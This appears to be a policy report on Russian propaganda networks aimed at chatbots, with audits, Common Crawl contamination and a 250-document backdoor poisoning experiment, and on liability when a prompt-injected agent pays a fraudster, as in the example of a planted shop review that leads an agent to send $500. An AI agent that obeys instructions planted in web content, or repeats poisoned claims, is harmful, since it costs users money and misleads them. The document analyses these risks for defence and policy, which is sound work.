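Viginum, the French agency that tracks foreign interference online, attributes the network to TigerWeb, an IT company in Russian-occupied Crimea, according to Militarnyi's *Russia ‘Infected’ Chatbots with Propaganda*. The Daily Declaration (2025) counts at least 150 domains in 46 languages. The sites publish almost nothing original and mostly copy Russian state media, government agencies and pro-Kremlin social media accounts. The network published 3.6 million articles in 2024, or nearly 10,000 a day, according to Sadeghi and Blachez's (2025) report for the ratings company NewsGuard, *A Well-funded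 Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools*.

The web analytics company SimilarWeb estimated that one of the English sites had 955 visitors a month, and the network's accounts on X had an average of 23 followers. The American Sunlight Project concluded in *A Pro-Russia Content Network Foreshadows the Automated Future of Info Ops* (2025) that the network appeared to be set up to flood language models with pro-Kremlin content, a tactic it called "LLM grooming".

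This evidence is circumstantial, because a contractor paid by the article would also produce millions of pages that nobody reads. Another Russian operation provides better evidence of intent. Bloomberg obtained 73 internal documents from the Social Design Agency, a Russian company under US, British and EU sanctions. According to InternetUA's *Росія масово створює сайти із пропагандою та фейками, щоб маніпулювати ШІ* (2026), they include plans for imitations of Wikipedia and about 200,000 pages aimed at Germany, meant to influence search engines and chatbots. So at least some Russian propagandists are trying to manipulate chatbots, but it is much less clear how well this works.

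### Audits that disagree

For Sadeghi and Blachez's audit, NewsGuard tested ten chatbots on 15 false stories that the network had spread. It asked each chatbot about each story in three ways: innocently, with a leading question, and as someone trying to produce propaganda. The chatbots repeated the false story in 33.5% of answers, debunked it in 48.2% and did neither in the rest, according to The Decoder's *Russian fake news network floods western AI chatbots*. The journalist Daly reports that 56 of the 450 answers linked to Pravda sites. About 150 answers repeated a false story, so most of those didn't link to a Pravda site, and the audit can't show that the network caused them.

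Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues got a far lower figure the following month in *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (2025), published in the Harvard Kennedy School's *Misinformation Review*. They put 13 questions to four chatbots, repeatedly and from two cities, and only 5% of the answers confirmed a false claim. They also criticised NewsGuard for not publishing its full questions and scoring rules.

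For *Talking points*, an audit for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, Maristany de las Casas (2025) asked four chatbots about the war in Ukraine in five languages and checked whether they cited sources attributed to the Russian state. The chatbots did so in 18% of answers, but only two links in the audit came from the Pravda network. Citing a state source can be reasonable, for example when an answer about peace talks cites the Russian foreign ministry.

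The results of audits of 2026 models differ even more. For *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?*, Greene and Shapiro (2026) used software to generate 6,000 questions from Kremlin propaganda and ordinary news. They found that under 10% of answers to the propaganda questions agreed with the Kremlin's narrative, and an even smaller share of answers to the news questions did. But the Global Disinformation Index's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) found that Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large repeated pro-Kremlin claims in about 70% of answers.

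NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) describes a test, run with NewsGuard, of how chatbots handle false stories from Russia, China and Iran. InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026) reports on a chatbot audit by the think tank Demos that used claims from the Foundation to Battle Injustice, a sanctioned Russian organisation.

| Audit | Questions | Answers | What it counted | Result |
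|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sadeghi and Blachez, March 2025 | 15 false stories, asked three ways | 450 | Repeating the false story | 33% |
| Alyukov and colleagues, April 2025 | 13, on well-known and obscure claims | 416 | Confirming the false claim | 5% |
| Maristany de las Casas, October 2025 | 15, from neutral to hostile, in five languages | 300 | Citing a Russian state-attributed source | 18% |
| Demos, in InternetUA, July 2026 | Claims from one Russian organisation | 3,000 | Supporting or strengthening the claim | About 17% |
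| NPR, July 2026 | 30, on 15 false stories | 180 | Failing to debunk the story clearly | About 25% |
| GDI, October 2026 | Claims with little or no mainstream coverage | 256 | Repeating the claim, even with a warning | About 70% |
| Greene and Shapiro, December 2026 | 6,000, from propaganda and news | Nearly 90,000 | Agreeing with a Kremlin narrative | Under 10% |

### How the questions change the result

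One of GDI's questions was whether Russia had taken control of Volnoye, a Ukrainian village. It hadn't, but Russian state media said it had, and mainstream outlets had published nothing about it. Mistral answered yes. Claude reported the Russian defence ministry's claim and added that it could find no independent confirmation. GDI counted both answers as repeating the claim, whereas Alyukov and colleagues would have counted only Mistral's. Counting only answers that present a claim as true lowers GDI's 70% to about 20% for Claude and 34% for Mistral.

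These rates are still high because GDI deliberately chose data voids, topics on which reliable sources have published little or nothing. Suppose a chatbot gives false answers to 40% of questions about data voids and to 2% of all others. An audit that draws half its questions from data voids will correctly report a rate of 21%, but if only one in 1,000 of users' real questions concerns a data void, the rate in ordinary use is about 2%. Outsiders don't know the real mix of questions, and Alyukov and colleagues want AI companies to publish aggregated data on it.

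The wording of a question also affects how often chatbots cite Russian state-attributed sources. In the audit by Maristany de las Casas, they did so 11% of the time for neutral questions, 18% for biased questions, and 24% for demands for evidence supporting a pro-Russian view.

Small sets of questions also make results vary more. In NewsGuard's separate audit of false claims in the news, the failure rate went from 40% in June 2025 to 25% in July and 35% in August. The January 2026 edition, the *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026), used ten claims, so one unusually convincing hoax could change the result considerably.

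NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) reported that false answers rose from 18% in August 2024 to 35% a year later. But over the same year, refusals to answer fell from 31% to zero as chatbots gained live search, according to beSpacific's *Chatbots Spread Falsehoods 35% of the Time*. The share of responses that debunked the claim must therefore also have risen, from 51% to 65%.

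Greene and Shapiro's audit is much larger, so its averages are more stable. However, its 6,000 questions come from software and are not a sample of what people ask. A low average can also hide a serious weakness on a few topics.

Alyukov and colleagues argue that data voids explain their results better than grooming does. They reason that successful grooming would have produced links to Pravda sites in answers to all kinds of questions. But all 34 answers with such links followed questions about narrow claims, and none followed the three questions about widely debunked ones. This is good evidence against a broad effect, but a sensible manipulator would target data voids, and can create one by inventing a story that nobody else has covered. Riddle, an online publication about Russia, similarly argues that these findings don't contradict NewsGuard's.

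Unlike most other audits, NPR's compared chatbots with search engines. It counted how often chatbots failed to challenge a false story at all, and how often every relevant link on a search engine's first page repeated it. The chatbots did better than the search engines, but the AI summaries above search results did worse, particularly Bing's.

### Live search and training

Most of these audits used chatbots connected to live search. A developer can fairly quickly stop a propaganda site from influencing these chatbots' answers by excluding it from the search results. Undoing the effect of propaganda in the training data is harder and may require retraining the model.

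*Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), by the Atlantic Council's research group DFRLab, found about 40,000 English Pravda pages in Common Crawl by November 2025, up from 37 a year earlier. These pages are a tiny share of the archive, which adds roughly 2 billion pages each month, and developers filter the archive before training on it.

DFRLab also gave the first sentence of known articles to Llama 3.1 405B, an open model from Meta, to see whether it would complete them. It reproduced an article by the state broadcaster RT about supposed American biological laboratories in Ukraine almost word for word. Common Crawl had archived that article at least 17 times. But DFRLab couldn't get the model to reproduce articles from another Russian propaganda site, even though the archive held nearly 10,000 of its pages. The model's training data ended in December 2023, before most Pravda articles existed, so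 the test is weak evidence about the Pravda network. A model that can recite an article won't necessarily present its claims as true when someone asks about the subject.

The evidence is stronger that a government can influence models through training if it controls much of the text in a language. According to NPR, a 2026 study in *Nature* found that models gave more positive answers about China's government and leaders in Chinese than in English, with a similar pattern for other countries with little media freedom. But the Chinese government has shaped its country's media for decades, which is very different from setting up a few hundred spam sites.

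### The 250-document experiment

In October 2025, Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute published an experiment on data poisoning. They trained models of four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, on data that included planted documents containing a rare trigger phrase followed by gibberish. About 250 of these documents were enough to make models of every size produce gibberish when given the phrase, even though the largest had trained on more than 20 times as much text as the smallest. Many people would have expected the additional text to dilute the attack.

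DFRLab overstates the experiment's result by citing it as showing that 250 documents can compromise the answers of "very large" models. The trigger phrase appeared nowhere else in the training data, so no other documents contradicted what the model learned about it, whereas an enormous number of accurate articles contradict a false claim about who started the war in Ukraine. Producing gibberish after a phrase is also a much simpler behaviour than arguing for a political view in answer to differently worded questions. And a model with 13 billion parameters is not very large, since the Llama model that DFRLab tested has about 30 times as many.

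The experiment may be more relevant to a claim like the one about Volnoye, because there is little or no accurate text to counter it. But it didn't test whether models would learn false claims of any kind, and live search could still correct a model that did.

### Who could act

**Developers** can exclude propaganda sites from search results or give them less weight. GDI tested an exclusion list of 191 sites on Claude. Those sites appeared in the search results for 30 of 34 answers without the list and for only one with it. Yet the number of answers that agreed with the false claim hardly changed (10 in one condition and 13 in the other). The sample is small, but the reason may be that the same stories are available on sites the list doesn't cover. Techdirt's *Automated ‘Pravda’ Propaganda Network Retooled To Embed Pro-Russian Narratives* relays NewsGuard's warning that the network keeps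 adding domains and that its stories also exist elsewhere. For example, Maristany de las Casas found ChatGPT citing an RT article that an Azerbaijani website had reposted.

**Publishers** can fill data voids. NPR reports that research by Morgan Wack and others found that fact-checking articles in the training data could greatly improve models' answers about the same claims. But a propagandist can invent the capture of a village in a minute, while a reporter may need a day to establish that it didn't happen, and few people would read the resulting article. Paywalls and blocks on AI crawlers widen the gap, FDD's *AI-Amplified Narratives* (2026) points out, because state media are free to read. Search and AI companies benefit from reporting that checks false claims, so they could help pay for it.

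**Researchers** can run audits regularly and publish their questions, but a company can then fix how its product handles those questions and little else. After NPR told Microsoft which searches had failed, Bing stopped showing an AI summary for them. Software that generates new questions, like Greene and Shapiro's, makes such narrow fixes harder.

**Governments** can investigate who runs a network, as Viginum did, and publish the evidence for others to use. They can also impose sanctions, though these didn't stop the Social Design Agency from making new plans. Sanctions on media are hard to apply to chatbots. The EU has banned RT and other Russian outlets, but Maristany de las Casas asked the European Commission in 2025 to clarify what a chatbot must do when its search finds them. The problem persisted in September 2026, when Euronews' *AI chatbots serve up content from Russia's sanctioned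 state-run outlets, RSF finds* (2026) covered new findings from the press freedom group RSF.

### Who decides which sources to distrust?

Maristany de las Casas proposes that AI companies jointly maintain a list of state-attributed sources and either block or label them. This would save each company from repeating the same research, but it would also give whoever controls the list some power over what several chatbots can tell their users.

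The danger is greatest when a list or test targets opinions. Ars Technica's *These LLMs are the best at resisting Russian propaganda* (2026) describes a government-sponsored Estonian institute's benchmark, which ranks models on whether they avoid taking positions on topics Russia uses in its strategic narratives. Estonia has good reason to worry about Russian propaganda, but propaganda often uses facts. Ukraine's difficulty in recruiting soldiers is both real and a Russian talking point, and a model that learned to avoid the subject would be less useful to everyone. Alyukov and colleagues add that alarm about disinformation can increase public support for repressive policies.

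A list based on who controls a site is easier to defend, because an outlet can challenge evidence about its ownership or editors. Compiling the list still involves judgement. FDD, a think tank in Washington, wants developers to give less weight to state-controlled media from Qatar and Turkey as well as Russia and China. Many democracies also fund broadcasters, so whoever compiles the list would have to distinguish public funding from government control of the reporting. Covert sites are even harder to classify, since the evidence linking them to a state may come from intelligence agencies that won't publish it.

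Labelling sources does less damage than blocking them when a list is wrong. A user who asks about Volnoye can learn something from the defence ministry's claim if the chatbot says where it came from and that nobody else has confirmed it. Although GDI tested an exclusion list, it also accepts that chatbots may use state media if they name the source and add the missing context.

Even without a shared list, chatbots wouldn't be neutral, because every developer already decides how its search system ranks sources, usually without explaining its choices. A published list with a right of appeal would at least let outsiders object. The Pravda network could also use the list to see which domains to replace, though it could find that out anyway by asking a chatbot.

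## Government standards and liability for hijacked agents

Suppose Maria asks her agent to buy a printer for under $200 and gives it access to her bank account. A stranger has posted a review on the shop's page that tells AI assistants the shop requires a refundable $500 deposit by bank transfer, and gives an account number. The agent sends the money, and the stranger withdraws it before Maria notices.

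The stranger owes Maria $500 but will probably never pay. Five other parties could have prevented the loss, and most of them have a reason not to pay for it.

| Party | Possible precaution | Position after the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Maria | Give the agent no access to her bank | Bears the loss if nobody else does |
| Model developer | Train the model to ignore planted instructions | May have no contract with Maria if another company runs the agent |
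| Company running the agent | Require her approval for any new payee | Its terms usually limit what it owes |
| Shop | Remove the review | US law largely protects sites from liability for users' posts, and EU law protects hosts until they know of illegal content |
| Bank | Question a first payment to an unknown account | Can reply that the order came through Maria's own login |

Franklin and colleagues call this problem the "Accountability Gap". They say that if a hijacked agent commits a financial crime, the law has not settled how to divide liability among the agent's operator, the model's provider and the website's owner. They don't mention the bank, although payment law comes closest to answering Maria's question.

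Contracts give Maria little help. OpenAI's terms for US consumers, for example, have long capped its liability at $100 or what the customer paid in the previous year, whichever is greater. Someone on a $20 monthly plan could recover at most $240. European and British consumer law can override such a cap if it is unfair, but Maria might have to go to court to establish whether it is.

According to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), Anthropic warned investors in its filing to go public that the existing law of agency, product liability and professional negligence had developed around human decisions. The company said it was unclear when an AI agent's actions could legally bind its user.

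### Who pays under payment law

In the United States, Regulation E covers electronic transfers from consumers' bank accounts. A transfer is unauthorised if someone other than the consumer started it without actual authority and the consumer got no benefit from it. But if a consumer gives a card or login to another person who then exceeds the agreed limits, the consumer is liable until she tells the bank to stop accepting that person's transfers.

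The US law firm Goodwin applies the same rule to AI agents in *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026) and considers disputes between users and banks largely settled. On this view, Maria loses the $500. Lande takes nearly the opposite view in *New Reg E Liability* (2026), warning that AI agents could dramatically increase what banks owe. Chargeflow, a company that helps merchants fight payment disputes, found no guidance on the question from the US consumer finance regulator in its *Agentic Commerce Regulation in 2026* (2026).

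Goodwin's reading seems more natural, but calling it "settled" goes too far. The rule was written for cases like a relative borrowing a card. Regulation E defines a "person" as a human being or an organisation, so the agent doesn't qualify, though the company running it might. A court could also decide that the stranger, rather than the agent, started the transfer.

A lot of money depends on the answer. If the transfer was unauthorised and Maria reports it promptly, she would normally lose no more than $50. Benton (2025) explains in *Consumer Liability for Unauthorized Transactions Under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act* that a customer's negligence doesn't raise this limit, even when she has written her PIN on her card.

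Maria would have a better chance with a credit card. The test for authority is broader and probably favours the bank, but she could dispute a purchase that never arrived. Goodwin notes that the merchant usually bears the loss in such a dispute. If the merchant is a fraudster who has vanished, its payment processor may have to bear the loss instead. Businesses have less protection. If a company's bank follows an agreed and commercially reasonable security procedure in good faith, the company generally has to accept the payment even if nobody authorised it.

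In the EU and the UK, banks normally have to refund an unauthorised payment unless the customer acted fraudulently or with gross negligence. Both also generally require a two-step check for online payments that shows the customer the amount and the payee. This check might have protected Maria, because she would have seen a request on her phone to approve $500 to a name she didn't recognise. But if she tapped "approve" without reading it, the bank would have good evidence that she consented.

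Liability is harder to assign when the agent had some authority to act. *When an AI agent makes the wrong payment, who carries the loss?* (2026), by the UK law firm Ashfords, gives the example of an agent that picks a fraudulent merchant because of manipulated web content. The payment may pass every technical check even though the user would never have agreed to it. The think tank CERRE finds that EU rules give little guidance on how to divide such a loss between the consumer, the agent's provider and the trader.

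Another UK rule could help. Since October 2024, banks have usually had to refund up to £85,000 to consumers whom a fraudster tricks into making a bank transfer. The sending and receiving banks each pay half, so both have a reason to stop the fraud. But the rule covers a consumer who was deceived, and in this case the stranger deceived her software.

In July 2026, HM Treasury asked whether the rules on consent, authentication and liability need to change for payments made by AI agents. The consultation closed on October 6, and Chargeflow found no government response by mid-November. According to Pinsent Masons, the government wants industry to lead on standards but is open to legislation.

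### The precedent of payment cards

The major card networks dealt with a similar division of responsibility in 2004 by agreeing on common security rules for anyone who handles card data, the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS). The rules include encrypting card numbers sent over public networks and restricting who can see them. The networks enforce the standard through contracts that let them fine a merchant's bank, which passes the fine on to the merchant. Any shop that wants to accept cards therefore has to follow the rules, whatever country it is in.

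Contracts made the rules binding but didn't ensure that merchants kept following them. Verizon found that 55.4% of the organisations it assessed for 2016 complied fully, compared with 27.9% for 2019. These organisations had paid for an assessment, so the figures may not represent all merchants. Certification also didn't guarantee security. Assessors certified the retailer Target in September 2013, a few months before thieves stole data on about 40 million cards from its systems.

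The magnetic stripe on an older payment card holds fixed data that a thief can copy, while a chip produces a new code for each purchase. Before the 2015 liability shift for chip cards, the bank that issued a card in the United States usually paid for counterfeit fraud in shops, so a shop that bought a chip reader would have been spending its own money mainly to protect the bank.

On October 1, 2015, the card networks changed who paid for counterfeit card fraud. If a thief used a counterfeit copy of a chip card at a shop that couldn't read chips, the loss now fell on the shop's side instead of on the bank that issued the card. If the shop could read chips but the bank had issued a card without one, the bank still paid. The networks didn't require anyone to buy a chip reader, and they delayed the change until 2021 for petrol stations, whose pumps were expensive to replace.

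Visa reported that the number of US merchant locations accepting chip cards grew from about 392,000 in September 2015 to about 3.7 million in 2019, roughly 80% of storefronts. It also reported that losses from counterfeit cards at merchants that had upgraded were 87% lower in March 2019 than in September 2015. Visa was judging its own policy and left out merchants that hadn't upgraded, but a fall this large is hard to explain any other way.

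Fraud also moved online, where a chip makes no difference because the buyer only types in a number. The US Federal Reserve's *Changes in U.S. Payments Fraud from 2012 to 2016* (2018) estimated that in-person card fraud fell from $3.68 billion in 2015 to $2.91 billion in 2016, while remote card fraud rose from $3.40 billion to $4.57 billion, so the total rose. Online shopping was also growing, so only part of the increase in remote fraud came from thieves who switched because they could no longer copy cards.

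The liability shift for chip cards worked because it was easy to check which side had failed to adopt the technology, since a terminal either reads chips or doesn't. No one can inspect an agent and establish that it resists manipulation, so a similar rule for agents would have to depend on something easier to check, such as whether the company running the agent recorded what its user had authorised.

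### How agents record permission to pay

Payment companies have begun to build such records. Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025. In its first version, if the user is present, the merchant signs a list of the goods and the price, and the user approves it with a cryptographic signature from her own device. If she won't be present, she signs her conditions in advance, such as "a printer under $200". The payment company can then compare the purchase with what she signed.

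AP2 would have shown that Maria had not approved the $500 deposit to the stranger. Google gave the protocol to the FIDO Alliance, an industry standards body, in April 2026, and AP2 is still in development. Mastercard's related system, Verifiable Intent, links the user's identity and instructions to the agent's action in a record that is hard to alter.

Stripe and OpenAI's Agentic Commerce Protocol uses a payment token that works only with a particular seller and up to a particular amount. This can stop a hijacked agent from paying anyone else, which is better than having to prove afterwards that the payment was wrong. ChatGPT Wallet, which OpenAI launched on November 13, 2026, with Visa, Mastercard and American Express, asks the user to approve each payment with a check such as Face ID.

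None of this helps if the agent logs in to Maria's bank and makes an ordinary transfer. Once card payments by agents became harder to abuse, attackers would have good reason to switch to bank transfers, just as card thieves moved online.

A signed record also doesn't settle every dispute. Suppose Maria authorises any printer under $200, and a fake review persuades the agent to buy a worthless one for $190, which meets her conditions. TinyFish's *Market Pulse* points out that Visa's rules preserve what the agent processed but not its reasoning. To show that someone manipulated the agent, Maria would also need a copy of the page as the agent saw it, because the attacker may have deleted the review. Ashfords therefore wants providers to keep the instructions, the permissions, the information the agent relied on and any warning signs. The bank may have none of these records. PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs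 Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) describes a November 2026 banking conference where panellists discussed how a bank could verify what a shopper had delegated when it may see only what the agent spent.

Visa has gone furthest in assigning responsibility. *Visa's Agentic Payment Rules Expose Compliance Tensions* (Witherspoon, Carroll and Perfetti, 2026) reports that Visa released a framework for agent payments on April 18, 2026. According to Chargeflow, the current version, dated October 24, requires a company whose agents pay with Visa cards to get the cardholder's consent, verify her identity, follow only the criteria she set and keep order confirmations available for at least 120 days. Visa can disqualify a company from offering agent payments.

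But the rules also make the cardholder "responsible for any actions taken by an Agentic Payment Provider". This is nearly the reverse of the chip-card shift, which moved the loss to a business that had neglected a precaution. Visa's rule puts the loss first on the customer, who usually can't see or repair the weakness. The rule may matter less than it sounds, because Visa created no new procedure for disputes over agent purchases, so the existing ones apply. A private contract also can't remove US consumers' legal protection against unauthorised transactions. Goodwin thinks users could still sue the agent's provider for breach of contract or for exceeding its authority.

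Visa could copy the chip-card rule more closely. The agent's provider would pay if it had no signed record of permission. The bank would pay if the provider had sent a valid record and the bank had approved a purchase that did not match it. Maria would pay only for purchases she had actually allowed. This would give both companies a reason to adopt the same protocol, but it would not settle who pays when a manipulated agent buys something within the limits Maria set.

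### What governments require and what they advise

The main US federal work on agent security comes from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In January 2026, CAISI asked companies and researchers how to measure and reduce threats to agents, including indirect prompt injection. In February, NIST announced an initiative to work with industry to develop standards for agents, covering security and identity.

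CAISI can also test products. In January 2025 its predecessor published an experiment on an agent running on a 2024 Claude model. Existing attacks succeeded 11% of the time, and new ones the testers designed for that agent succeeded 81% of the time. The model is now long outdated, but the result shows why a fixed test makes a poor legal standard.

Nobody has to follow NIST's advice on agents unless another rule or a contract requires it. Federal agencies could face such a rule quickly, because Homeland Security can order them to adopt security measures, as it did with email authentication. The advice can also carry some legal weight without such a rule, because a court deciding whether a developer was careless may consider what NIST recommended at the time.

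The EU has binding rules, but they cover only part of the problem. The AI Act requires "high-risk" systems to be robust and secure, including measures against data poisoning and inputs designed to make a model fail. An amendment that took effect on July 27, 2026, postponed these requirements until December 2, 2027, for the uses the Act lists, such as credit scoring, and until August 2, 2028, for AI built into certain regulated products. Chargeflow notes that shopping agents are not among the listed uses.

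Since August 2025, developers of the most capable general-purpose models have had separate duties to test those models against attacks, protect them and report serious incidents. These duties concern very large-scale risks, so they may lead to better models without giving Maria a claim for $500.

The Cyber Resilience Act applies to some agents. Since September 11, 2026, manufacturers of software and connected devices sold in the EU have had to report any vulnerability they know attackers are exploiting. A first warning is due within 24 hours and a fuller report within 72 hours. The Act covers a product and the online processing it needs to work, so it very probably covers a downloadable browser with a built-in agent that depends on the maker's servers. It probably doesn't cover an agent available only through a website, because it generally leaves pure online services to other laws.

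It is less clear what a company has to report. If a planted review hijacks Maria's agent, an attacker has exploited a weakness in the product. But a reworded review might exploit the same weakness the next day, and filing a new report for every wording would be pointless. Regulators could reasonably ask for reports on each new method of attack and each case of serious harm. The reports go to national cybersecurity teams and the EU's cybersecurity agency, so outsiders may learn little from them. The Act's main security requirements apply only from December 11, 2027.

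A revised EU directive on product liability, which member states must apply from December 9, 2026, treats software as a product and makes manufacturers liable for defects without proof of carelessness. It only partly addresses the accountability gap, because it covers injury, damaged property and lost personal data but not purely financial loss. Maria would therefore have a stronger case if the hijacked agent had deleted her family photographs. The European Commission also proposed a separate law on AI liability but withdrew it in 2025.

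The Digital Fairness Act, which the Commission proposed on November 11, 2026, would regulate shopping agents directly. According to Chargeflow, people would choose whether an agent must confirm every contract, only some of them, or none. A provider with a financial interest in a purchase would have to disclose it and ask for confirmation, whatever the customer's setting. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) reports that the law would carry fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover and start to apply 12 months after it enters into force. The European Parliament and the member states still have to agree to it. These settings would help against injection only if ordinary software enforced them, since a hijacked model can't be trusted to ask for confirmation.

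British guidance is more specific about the threat but has less legal force. The UK government's voluntary code on the cybersecurity of AI, published in January 2025, lists indirect prompt injection and data poisoning as risks. The National Cyber Security Centre has told developers to limit what an agent can do when an injection succeeds. In 2023, it and the US agency CISA wrote guidelines on secure AI development, which agencies from 16 other countries endorsed. In 2025, American, Australian, New Zealand and British agencies jointly published advice on protecting AI data.

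| Measure | Whom it binds | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| NIST's work on agents | Nobody directly | Advice and standards in development |
| AI Act, robustness duties | Providers of high-risk systems | From December 2027 or August 2028 |
| AI Act, most capable models | Their developers | In force |
| Cyber Resilience Act, reporting | Makers of covered products, probably including downloaded agents | In force |
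| Product liability directive | Manufacturers, but not for purely financial loss | From December 9, 2026 |
| Digital Fairness Act | Traders that offer shopping agents | Proposal |
| UK code and allied guidance | Nobody directly | Advice |
| Visa's rules | Companies in its network, by contract | In force |

Most of these measures try to prevent hijacking or give authorities information about it. They don't decide who repays Maria.

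### Strict liability and negligence

Under strict liability, the company running the agent would pay for a hijacking even if it had taken every reasonable precaution. Under negligence, it would pay only if it had been careless. A formula that the American judge Learned Hand set out in 1947 treats leaving out a precaution as careless if

B < P × L

where B is the cost of the precaution, P is the probability of the harm it would prevent, and L is the size of the loss.

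Suppose that checking every new payee costs a company $0.30 per user per year and lowers each user's annual chance of losing $500 from 0.2% to 0.1%. The check reduces the expected loss per user from $1.00 to $0.50 a year. Leaving it out would be negligent because it saves more than it costs. Strict liability would also lead the company to install it, because the company would otherwise have to pay for the losses the check would have prevented.

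Under negligence, users bear the remaining $0.50 once the company has installed the check. Under strict liability the company bears it, so one with ten million users would pay $5 million a year and would keep looking for ways to reduce that sum. That incentive matters when attackers adapt, because a court deciding negligence can only consider precautions that someone has already thought of. Strict liability also spares Maria from having to prove what went wrong inside a system whose records the company holds, which few people would hire an expert to do just to recover $500.

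A guaranteed refund invites fraud, because someone could plant an instruction, have their own agent send $500 to a friend, and claim the money back. The company would need to investigate claims, which would bring back some of the cost of proving fault. Strict liability could also drive out small developers, or lead them to operate through companies with no assets. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) suggests requiring agents to have registered capital or insurance. *The Agent Economy* (2026) proposes holding the agent's creator or operator liable at first, then moving gradually towards insurance and collateral. Insurers would need to know how often agents are hijacked to set sensible prices, but there is little public data on losses.

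*The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026), which concerns crimes committed through agents, would hold users strictly liable for risks that are common knowledge and developers strictly liable for systemic ones. That might be fair to a user who ignores a well-known danger, but it would be a poor rule for Maria's loss, because knowing that prompt injection exists doesn't help her see a hidden instruction.

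Negligence is fairer to a developer whose model resisted every known attack, or one that released an open model and can't control who connects it to a bank account. It can also divide a loss among several careless parties. If the shop left the review up after 20 complaints, a court could take that into account where the law on users' posts allows it. Negligence probably suits large business losses, which justify the cost of a proper investigation. For small consumer losses, its main effect may be to make victims give up their claims.

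### Safe harbours and waiting for evidence

A safe harbour protects a company from some or all liability if it follows a recognised standard. Ohio has had one since 2018 for certain lawsuits over data breaches. The best argument for a safe harbour is that it rewards a precaution immediately by lowering the company's risk of being sued. This gives a developer a reason to improve protection even if it is unsure whether customers will notice. Companies would also know in advance what the law expects of them.

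Target was certified as meeting the payment card industry's security standard shortly before its 2013 data breach, so a legal safe harbour based on certification could protect companies with inadequate defences. A standard for agents could become outdated within months, and attackers would study the defences that every protected company used. A safe harbour would be easier to justify for precautions that keep working when the model fails, such as spending limits, approval of new payees and complete records. It could protect a compliant company from penalties and large damages while still requiring it to refund the victim.

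Governments also have serious reasons to wait before legislating. Researchers have shown many successful attacks, but most injections found on the open web are pranks or attempts to keep crawlers away, and few confirmed financial losses are public. A law written now might lock in a design that better systems will soon replace. Chargeflow reports that in September 2026 Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the US Federal Trade Commission, said it was not the time for new laws on AI agents, but he also warned companies against using agents to escape blame.

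Companies are taking precautions voluntarily. *ChatGPT can now shop and pay on behalf of customers* (Global News, 2026) reported in June that ChatGPT's new ability to pay with Visa cards would come with spending limits, mandatory approval and a list of approved retailers. *Mastercard and Visa want AI bots at checkout* (Sataua, 2026) found that many shoppers were still reluctant to let an agent make the final decision. This reluctance gives companies a commercial reason to offer refunds before any law requires them to.

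Waiting is only useful if evidence accumulates. Maria may not notice a bad purchase, her bank may record it as authorised, and the company running the agent has no reason to publish the case. A duty to report confirmed hijackings and losses would cost far less than a liability regime, and the reports would show whether one was needed. The Cyber Resilience Act is a start, but it focuses on flaws in products, so reports under it won't show how many customers lost money.

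For consumer payments, the strongest option is probably to refund the customer first and let the banks and agent companies divide the loss afterwards, as UK banks do when a fraudster tricks a customer. These companies have the records, can spread the cost over many users, and can tell which of them skipped a check, though they would still have to investigate false claims. The same rule is harder to justify for a business that lets an agent run its finances, since the business can negotiate its own contract and buy insurance.

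### Prospects in the US Congress

Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027. WilmerHale (2026), in *The 2026 Midterms and AI*, expects AI to top the new Congress's agenda, with hearings and subpoenas. Any bill would need President Trump's signature or enough votes to override a veto. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress to preempt state AI laws, so a compromise might combine new federal duties with limits on what states can do.

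Unfinished bills lapse when the new Congress begins, including the AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in 2025 to let people sue over defective AI systems. Senator Warner's draft on agents' access to platforms would also need a sponsor to introduce it. In June, Representative Bill Foster, a Democrat, asked whether there was enough legal certainty about what happens when an agent's payment goes wrong, according to the Bank Policy Institute's *AI agents raise new questions around liability and consumer protection* (2026).

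The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which interprets Regulation E, may be able to make the narrowest useful change without Congress. It could clarify whether giving an agent access to an account is the same as lending someone a card. In March, the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that worries about regulation slowing the technology down, asked the bureau to ensure that people who use an approved agent keep their right to have errors corrected.
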